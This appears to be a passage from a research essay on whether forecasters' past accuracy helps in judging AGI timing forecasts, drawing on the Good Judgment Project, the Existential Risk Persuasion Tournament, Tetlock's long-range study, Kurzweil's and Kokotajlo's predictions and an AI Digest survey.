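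These forecasts agree closely, but the panelists may have started from the agency's projections, so the agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Growth from 36 to 92 GW is about 17% a year, compared with 4x a year in the worked example, but gigawatts measure electricity, and compute can grow much faster. New chips do more calculations per watt, and AI can take over capacity that companies now use for other things. If calculations per watt grew 1.4x a year and AI's share of capacity grew 1.3x a year, 17% growth in power would mean that AI compute more than doubled every year. The 1.4x and 1.3x are invented, and a forecaster would need to know the real figures.

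The forecast of 92 GW could also be quite wrong without much effect on the date of AGI. If AI compute were proportional to capacity, 108 GW would provide about 1.7 times as much as 62 GW, a difference that growth of 10x a year would cover in only three months. A low figure for 2030 would matter more if it reflected a permanent slowdown in growth, because the delay would then keep getting longer.

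### Limits other than hardware

Some critics think compute is the wrong place to start. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, argues that the hard part is estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra had no good way to do it. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If you multiply five guesses that are each typically off by a factor of two, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But this fails if one guess has no connection with reality. The reply gives the evolution anchor as an example, since more than 90% of its computation comes from nematode worms.

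Astral Codex Ten argues that the very high and very low anchors cancel out, and that the date barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, the human brain planning over hours or days. That answers the complaint about nematodes but doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to how much compute AGI needs.

The reply also argues that training compute has become a worse measure of progress. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a small change in a trend that spans twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply estimates that test-time compute gave developers about two years of progress at little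 cost, but that using much more of it would soon cost more than hiring people. A two-year difference matters far more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for 2050.

Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure even after it has happened. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

Data could be another limit. One XPT team pointed out that most human behaviour isn't in digital form, so for many tasks there is nothing to train on, however many chips a company has. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when a developer might have enough compute but still be held up by datasets, safety testing or regulation. She expected it to underestimate the chance after about fifty years, because by then someone might have found a different route to transformative AI.

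Limits on deployment matter more for some AGI questions than others. If a question resolves when a company demonstrates a system, the number of people who can use it doesn't matter. LEAP's definition, by contrast, sets a limit on running costs. A chip shortage could raise a system's costs above that limit, which would delay AGI under that definition even after someone had trained a capable enough model.

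Researchers and forecasters also disagree about how developers would respond to a chip shortage. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer chips. Some XPT forecasters expected the opposite, because companies that can't buy more compute have a stronger reason to use what they have efficiently. In a related argument against Cotra's date, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

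In the worked example, a shortage that cuts hardware growth to 1.5x a year puts AGI about ten years away if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, and 5.2 years away if it isn't affected. If the shortage pushed developers to improve algorithms 4x a year instead of 2.5x, AGI would take less than four years. A forecaster who predicted the shortage perfectly would still have to predict its effect on algorithmic progress to choose between these dates.

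## Does forecasting skill carry over to new subjects and longer horizons?

A good record on other questions could still help in judging an AGI forecast if accuracy depends more on how someone thinks than on what she is forecasting. A person who weighs evidence well and changes her mind in response to new information should have an advantage on almost any subject. Research on forecasting tournaments strongly supports this idea, at least for questions that resolve within about a year.

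### Forecasters who stay accurate

The best-known evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the next three months.

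Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years of the tournament. The volunteers chose which of the 199 questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question, to stop anyone from looking good by picking easy ones. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Each had answered only about 15 questions by then, but the gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the tournament and averaged 0.54 standard deviations.

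Forecasting skill extended beyond a single subject. Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region, answer format and how long they stayed open, and people who did well on one set tended to do well on the others. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the difference between forecasters.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites two figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. From one year to the next, forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept their status. If their success had been luck alone, most would have fallen back towards the average. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. Working with other top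 performers may explain some of this, because the project grouped them in elite teams, and teamwork also made ordinary volunteers more accurate.

Several factors associated with accuracy have nothing to do with politics. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on a test of abstract reasoning (a correlation of 0.23), were more likely to have taken a short training course in probability (0.17), and revised their forecasts more often. These should also help with questions about AI. Political knowledge was about as important as reasoning ability, but would be much less useful for AI.

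Some evidence suggests that practised forecasters can cope with an unfamiliar subject. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that a group on Metaculus appears to have outperformed experts in infectious disease modelling on several pandemic forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25–30%, according to AI Impacts. But an algorithm produced the project's forecasts by combining many people's answers, so the result is better evidence of the method's value than of any one forecaster's skill.

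### How far a record predicts the next score

Mellers and colleagues measured their forecasters' consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely people's average scores would match their averages on another, equally large set of similar questions. Alpha was 0.88, where 0 would mean that the differences between people were pure luck and 1 that they were perfectly stable.

An alpha this high is compatible with a very weak link between any two questions. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, then for k questions

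alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The volunteers answered 121 questions on average. With k = 121, an alpha of 0.88 requires an r of only about 0.06. The correlation between a forecaster's average over those questions and her score on one new question of the same kind is then

√(0.88 × 0.06) ≈ 0.2

So if her record is one standard deviation better than average, we should expect her to beat the average on the next question by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. This estimate is rough because the correlations surely vary and not everyone answered the same questions.

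A forecaster's record can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with their next score, because the better of two probabilities often gets the worse score on a single question. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and Ann says 70% while Bob says 50%. Bob will score better if the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten. We may have good reason to prefer Ann's probability even though we can't count on her scoring better.

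### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The questions in the Mellers study stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. Within that range, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers predicting events 100 days ahead. Over longer horizons, Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting*, the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had declined towards chance by five years out.

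Tetlock has since found an exception. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) evaluates forecasts he collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts if the subject was a large part of their work. The table gives average Brier scores.

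| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is the score from always forecasting the share of countries where the change really happened, which is a demanding baseline.

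The nuclear experts did slightly better 25 years ahead than the other forecasters did 10 years ahead. On average, they gave 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. On border questions, expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as the horizon.

This is evidence that some people can forecast decades ahead, but it depends on very few events. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The longest wait for any of them was 18 years, from the 1988 forecasts to North Korea's first test. Pakistan's tests came only a year after the 1997 forecasts but count as a success at all three horizons, so they account for part of the experts' good score at 25 years.

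Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and rarely, such as national borders, so that forecasters had a chance of predicting them. They warn that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. AI has changed much faster. The people who did better were experts on nuclear weapons, and the study didn't test whether people with good records on unrelated questions also did better on 25-year forecasts. The study is therefore better evidence for listening to specialists on some subjects than for trusting a good all-round forecaster on AGI.

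The results may help identify those subjects. Accuracy declined faster on questions about borders, where experts had no advantage even at five years. If this pattern holds more widely, an advantage on short-run questions suggests that someone understands the subject well enough to forecast further ahead. The comparison covers only two subjects, so this is only a hypothesis, but it is worth testing on AI.

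Bad arithmetic can also turn a good five-year forecast into a poor 25-year one. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave a country a chance of 10% or more over five years raised their 25-year forecasts by less than this rule requires, though the nuclear experts came closest. Anyone who forecasts AGI year by year could make the same mistake.

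The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which is closer to the AGI problem because it is a single event with enormous consequences. The nuclear experts gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Similarly, the record of someone who gives AGI a low chance every year will look good until the year it arrives.

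Over longer periods, the two groups' forecasts hardly differed. Both gave nuclear war about a 30% chance within 50 years and about a 40% chance within 100, so knowing which group had done better up to 2022 wouldn't change anyone's forecast for 2047 or 2097.

### A test on AI and biology

The forecasting record on AI itself is less encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (top generalist forecasters) on how language models might help people make biological weapons. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions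 about troubleshooting laboratory work.

Most people in both groups expected that ability only after 2030. By the time the study came out, tests had shown that OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025, already had it. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives o3's score on the full test as 43.8%, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields. The typical forecast was too late by about five years or more, even though the ability was close to arriving when the forecasts were made.

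The experts knew plenty of biology and the superforecasters had excellent records, so neither a lack of subject knowledge nor a lack of general forecasting skill fully explains the result. But the institute hadn't picked either group for its knowledge of AI. People who follow AI closely might have done better, which would fit Tetlock's finding about nuclear experts. The result also covers only one milestone, and the same thing, such as tests of older models, could have misled all 68 participants.

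The miss matters more than most because the question, which asked when AI would match highly skilled people at difficult intellectual work, resembles one about AGI timing. But reaching a test score is much easier than doing a virologist's whole job, so the miss doesn't prove that the same forecasters' AGI dates are too late.

The study's main forecasts, of epidemic risk, are almost impossible to score. The chance of twenty years without such an epidemic is 94% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 74% if it is 1.5%. Twenty years without one would therefore favour the lower figure by less than 1.3 to one.

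### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

People who cite an AGI date often support it with the forecaster's past successes, as they do with Ray Kurzweil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has said since 1999 that AI will match people by 2029. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total.

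Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009. The volunteers rated roughly half of the predictions right and half wrong. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. The 34 volunteers who sent in grades judged more than half of the statements clearly wrong.

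The wording of the predictions explains some of the difference between the grades Kurzweil gave his own predictions and the grades the volunteers gave them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague forecasts can be difficult or impossible to judge afterwards. If someone predicts that people will routinely wear computer displays in their glasses, a generous grader can mark it correct because such glasses are on sale, while a strict grader can mark it wrong because few people own them. The volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous, so their grades deserve more weight.

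These predictions are unlikely to have been selected for their success, because Kurzweil was already well known in 1999 and Armstrong used all the book's predictions for each year. Quoting only Kurzweil's hits, such as his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, makes his record look much better.

His predictions for 2019 are the most similar to his AGI forecast, because he made them twenty years ahead and many were about when a technology would come into everyday use. They did worse than his ten-year predictions, so his record gives hardly any support to the 2029 date. It doesn't refute the date either, since other forecasters now give similar dates for reasons that don't depend on him. His AGI forecast also relied heavily on the growth of computing power, which a failed prediction about glasses does little to test.

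### Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions

In his AI Impacts review of the Good Judgment Project, Kokotajlo cautions that the project's evidence may not apply to technological progress or to events further in the future. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes AI year by year from 2022. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular and that companies would spend heavily on ever larger models.

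He was less accurate about some dates. The essay has AI playing the negotiation game *Diplomacy* as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in late 2022. This one example doesn't undermine the essay's description of where AI was heading, but it shows that someone can be right about the direction and still be a few years off on the timing, which is what an AGI forecast tries to predict.

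The best-known praise for the essay comes from Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, who was not a neutral judge because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. The essay also ends before AGI arrives, so even a perfect grade wouldn't have tested Kokotajlo's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

People also probably noticed the essay because it came true. Suppose 200 people had written such essays in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of looking impressive by luck. About four would look impressive today, and readers would be sharing those four and ignoring the rest. The real number of similar essays was probably much smaller, and few people in 2021 made such detailed predictions, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the essay's success. But nobody can work out how much luck explains without knowing how many similar essays there were and how they turned out.

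*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's long-range study, praises the study for assessing a whole set of forecasts instead of picking out a particularly good or bad one. *AI 2027* comes closer to that standard than the 2021 essay because it was famous as soon as it appeared in April 2025, so it wasn't chosen for grading because of its later successes. Its subject is also much closer to AGI timing, because it describes the steps by which AI would take over AI research.

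The scenario's results so far are mixed. Events were well behind it in the first grading, but closer to it or even ahead in later ones. The forecasters did this grading themselves, and they deserve credit for publishing an unflattering result, but the grading involves many judgement calls. An independent group grading the same predictions, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil's, would provide better evidence.

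### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon have better forecasting records than any person. In a 2023 Metaculus tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better on yes-or-no questions than someone who always said 50%. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench leaderboard in October 2025, the best AI system had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute estimated that the best systems were improving by about 0.016 a year and would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

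A reader of the institute's announcement objected that it compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. That median is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members, so the comparison is stricter on the AI systems than it looks. A system could do worse than the median and still beat a typical superforecaster.

Some developers say their AI systems have already caught up with superforecasters. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better). But its developers tested it after the answers were known, and they acknowledge that a small share of its web searches returned information from after the forecast date. A live test on 64 market questions was too small to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market. In Metaculus's live comparisons, the site's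 best human forecasters still outperformed AI systems.

Even a clear win on ForecastBench would be little evidence that a forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive. Software generates about half of the questions from regularly updated data, such as conflict records, share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia pages. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A forecaster can do well on many of the data questions by working out how much a series usually moves in a month, but no such series exists for the arrival of AGI.

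The scored forecasts also cover short periods. ForecastBench includes questions about dates from a week to ten years ahead, but it has been running only since July 2024, so its scores don't yet include any forecast made three or more years in advance. A system could therefore rank first even if it couldn't forecast how AI will develop in the 2030s.

A single question about AGI would barely affect the ranking, even if its answer were known. In a pool of 500 questions, getting it completely wrong instead of completely right would raise a system's average Brier score by 1/500, or 0.002, which is a tenth of the gap between the best system and the superforecasters in October 2025.

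If several top AI systems gave the same date for AGI, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached the date separately, because the systems have learned from much the same text, including what people have written about when AGI will arrive.

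## Do forecasters with better short-run scores hold different views of the long run?

Nobody can check yet whether people who forecast well a year ahead also forecast AGI well, but researchers can run a weaker test by comparing those people's long-run forecasts with everyone else's. If the best short-run forecasters all expected AGI late, someone who trusts track records would have a reason to expect it late too. But if they disagree with each other as much as other forecasters do, their track records give no reason to prefer one date over another.

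### The 2022 tournament

The main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the compute forecasts discussed earlier. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The questions ranged from the next few years to 2100. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

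By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises the results. On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. (QuALITY tests how well a system understands long texts.)

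| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate every time on AI, but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

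Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Which group to believe about AGI therefore depends on which questions one treats as relevant. The four AI results favour the experts, but the whole set gives no reason to prefer either group.

The scores did separate the participants from the general public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the participant groups,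 but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

### Short-run accuracy and views of 2100

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also split participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates, but found no consistent relationship between accuracy and risk estimates. It concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible".

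This matters because the participants disagreed widely about AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the domain experts at 3%. If accurate forecasters had clustered near one of these estimates, their records would have been a reason to move towards that estimate.

How strong a relationship could the study have missed? With 169 people, a correlation between two unrelated things will fall between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples. For the 80 superforecasters alone, the range is about −0.22 to 0.22. Noisy scores make a real relationship look weaker than it is:

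observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the scores on any two questions had a correlation of about 0.06, as in the Good Judgment Project, scores over 38 questions would have a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of about 0.71. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.25, which the institute would probably have detected.

The real scores were probably less reliable. Many participants skipped questions, and only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered the ones on compute. Most participants were also either superforecasters or specialists, so they probably differed less in skill than ordinary volunteers do. Accuracy on AI alone is more relevant to AGI, but scores over just the four AI questions in the table would have a reliability of about 0.2. A true correlation of 0.3 would then shrink to about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 169 people. The tournament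 therefore gives fair evidence against a strong link between general accuracy and views of long-run risk, but it could easily have missed a link between those views and accuracy about AI.

A more basic limit of the correlation between accuracy and beliefs is that accurate people could be better long-run forecasters without holding different beliefs on average. To use dates instead of risks, suppose that AGI arrives in 2045. Half of the good short-run forecasters had said 2040 and half 2050, while half of the poor ones had said 2030 and half 2060. Both groups average 2045, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the date people gave, but the good forecasters were off by five years and the poor ones by fifteen.

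In that example, a good record is a reason to trust one person's date over another's, but it makes no difference to someone who uses the group average. Metaculus and some other platforms publish a group average that gives more weight to people with better past scores. If the tournament's result holds more widely, that weighting will barely change the central forecast on long-run questions, even if it improves forecasts for next year.

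The result is also about risk, and people can disagree about risk while agreeing about when AGI will arrive. But the two are connected, since the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from AI when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

### Good records on both sides

For questions that won't resolve for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Before any outcomes were known, a commenter on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* wrote that the participants who did best on this measure also gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk, and suggested that this might be a reason to favour the superforecasters' view.

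The later scores on real outcomes don't support that suggestion, and reciprocal scoring could have produced the pattern by itself. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were. Anyone who does that will get a poor reciprocal score, whether or not they are right about AI.

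A commenter in the same discussion compared the tournament's superforecasters with Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters who also have strong records. Thirteen Samotsvety members gave a 25% chance that AI would take over against human wishes by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. A takeover need not kill anyone, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the questions. But the gap is more than tenfold, and the commenter thought it large enough to show a real disagreement. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology, while the tournament had more people and rewarded them for their answers.

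Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either side's views. The article suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when any result that could embarrass them is far off.

That may be part of it, but the pattern would also appear if everyone reasoned carefully. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily until it can do its own research, and then much faster, will give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100. Her short-run score can't show whether she is right about what happens later or whether she is biased.

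### A survey of forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, allows short-run scores to be compared with views on AI timing instead of risk. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what would happen in AI by the end of that year. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI. They also gave a date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outdo people at every task. Half expected it by 2030.

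Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The table's last column shows how often people's 80% ranges contained the answer, which should be about 80% of the time.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
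| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

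(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share of ranges that contained it may be out of date.)

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Some respondents had thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill.

Respondents were furthest off on revenue, forecasting about half the true figure. This was partly because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as its starting value. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion in revenue. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion would have been too low. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third in the survey and made the same kind of error. She wrote on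 the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores of people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The early group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.24 for the later group's advantage, so a large average difference between the groups is unlikely.

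People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Since the overall median was close to the actual score on most benchmarks, the early group's forecasts were probably a little too high, and the later group's a little too low. If AI had advanced faster in 2025, the early group would probably have been more accurate on several benchmarks at once, so the five results are closer to one test than to five independent ones.

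The comparison also left out most of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Ninety per cent of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of the later group's dates were in the 2030s. Only about forty people expected it after 2040, too few to say much about forecasters who think it is many decades away.

### Agreement on benchmarks, disagreement on AGI

It seems natural that someone who expects AGI late should also expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. But a forecast of AGI has two parts:

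AGI date = date when AI masters the benchmarks + time from then until AGI

Suppose Ann and Bob give the same forecast for every benchmark, and both expect AI to master today's benchmarks by the end of 2027. Ann expects AGI three years after that, in 2030, and Bob expects it 25 years after, in 2052. They will get the same score on every benchmark question, so their record on those questions can't show which of them is more likely to be right about AGI, however long it gets.

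Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 at the time, while Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards AGI. They could disagree about this even if they forecast the same benchmark scores for next year.

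There is good reason to doubt that benchmarks reveal much. RE-Bench was designed to measure how far AI can automate AI research, but its tasks give quick, clear feedback and few involve doing several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A system could match human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research project.

Questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory could better distinguish Ann's view from Bob's. If benchmarks greatly exaggerate how useful AI is, customers should be slow to pay for it. Revenue grew faster than even a group of people who expect AGI early had predicted, which counts somewhat against Bob. But this is only one year of data, and revenue can grow because many more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, which doesn't require anything close to AGI.

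The 2026 survey adds a question on uplift, meaning the gain in working speed, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what Lifland and Erdil disagree about, but it is harder to measure, so the answer may be less clear.

The distinction also affects how to interpret an early miss by the LEAP panel. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

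A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in twenty, and when many models take the test, the best score is likely to include some luck. The forecast for 2030 still looks much too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or higher. But the error is weaker evidence about the pace of AI than the jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

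The same panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. How much the programming result should change that date depends on each panelist's reasons for choosing it. A panelist who expected AGI late because she thought AI would learn to program slowly should now expect it earlier, but one who shares Erdil's doubts about benchmarks has much less reason to change her date. The panelists also disagreed about the benchmark itself, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to find out what the most accurate panelists believe about other subjects.

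### What the 2030 question can settle

One of the tournament's AGI questions, whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, resolves fairly soon. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%. The most likely answer is no, which will provide hardly any evidence about which group understood AGI better.

To see how strongly an answer favours one forecast over another, divide the probability that one gave to that answer by the probability that the other gave to it. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio. If the answer is no, the ratio is

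0.99 / 0.91 ≈ 1.09

in favour of the superforecasters. If the answer is yes, it is

0.09 / 0.01 = 9

in favour of the experts.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely to be the better guide. If the question resolves no, she should give the superforecasters about a 52% chance of being the better guide. If it resolves yes, she should give the experts a 90% chance. It would take about 26 independent questions with the same forecasts, all resolving no, to favour the superforecasters as strongly as a single yes would favour the experts.

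Even if the experts' 9% is exactly right, there is a 91% chance that the answer will be no and the superforecasters will get the better score. That score would be very weak evidence that the superforecasters were right about AGI. The answer also depends on Bostrom's opinion, and he could say yes to a system that other people would not call AGI, or no to one that they would.

The experts gave the event nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the two groups' Brier scores would be almost equally good or bad whatever happens. If the event doesn't happen, the superforecasters would score 0.0001 and the experts 0.0081, both excellent. If it does, they would score about 0.98 and 0.83, both terrible.

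The four AI results so far provide stronger evidence than a no in 2030 would. For each, the experts had given the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, overstates the evidence. If the four count as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is a little under 3 to 1, and a no in 2030 would reduce it to about 2.6 to 1.

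These ratios compare how well the groups forecast AI test results. They would apply in full to AGI forecasts only if the group that was less surprised by the results is also better at judging what comes after the tests. Lifland and Erdil disagree about that part of the forecast.

In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

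Such questions are hard to find because a result that would change someone's mind a lot is usually one she thinks unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%. She thinks a question has a 25% chance of resolving yes, and a yes would raise her estimate to 32%. A no must then lower it to 16%, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her current one (0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%). The more likely result would therefore move her only four percentage points closer to the sceptics.

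Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with careful records of who was accurate. These tournaments would make short-run scores more reliable and any link between accuracy on AI and views about AGI easier to detect. But Sarma and colleagues describe extending the method to long-range questions as an open problem, and better short-run scores wouldn't solve it.

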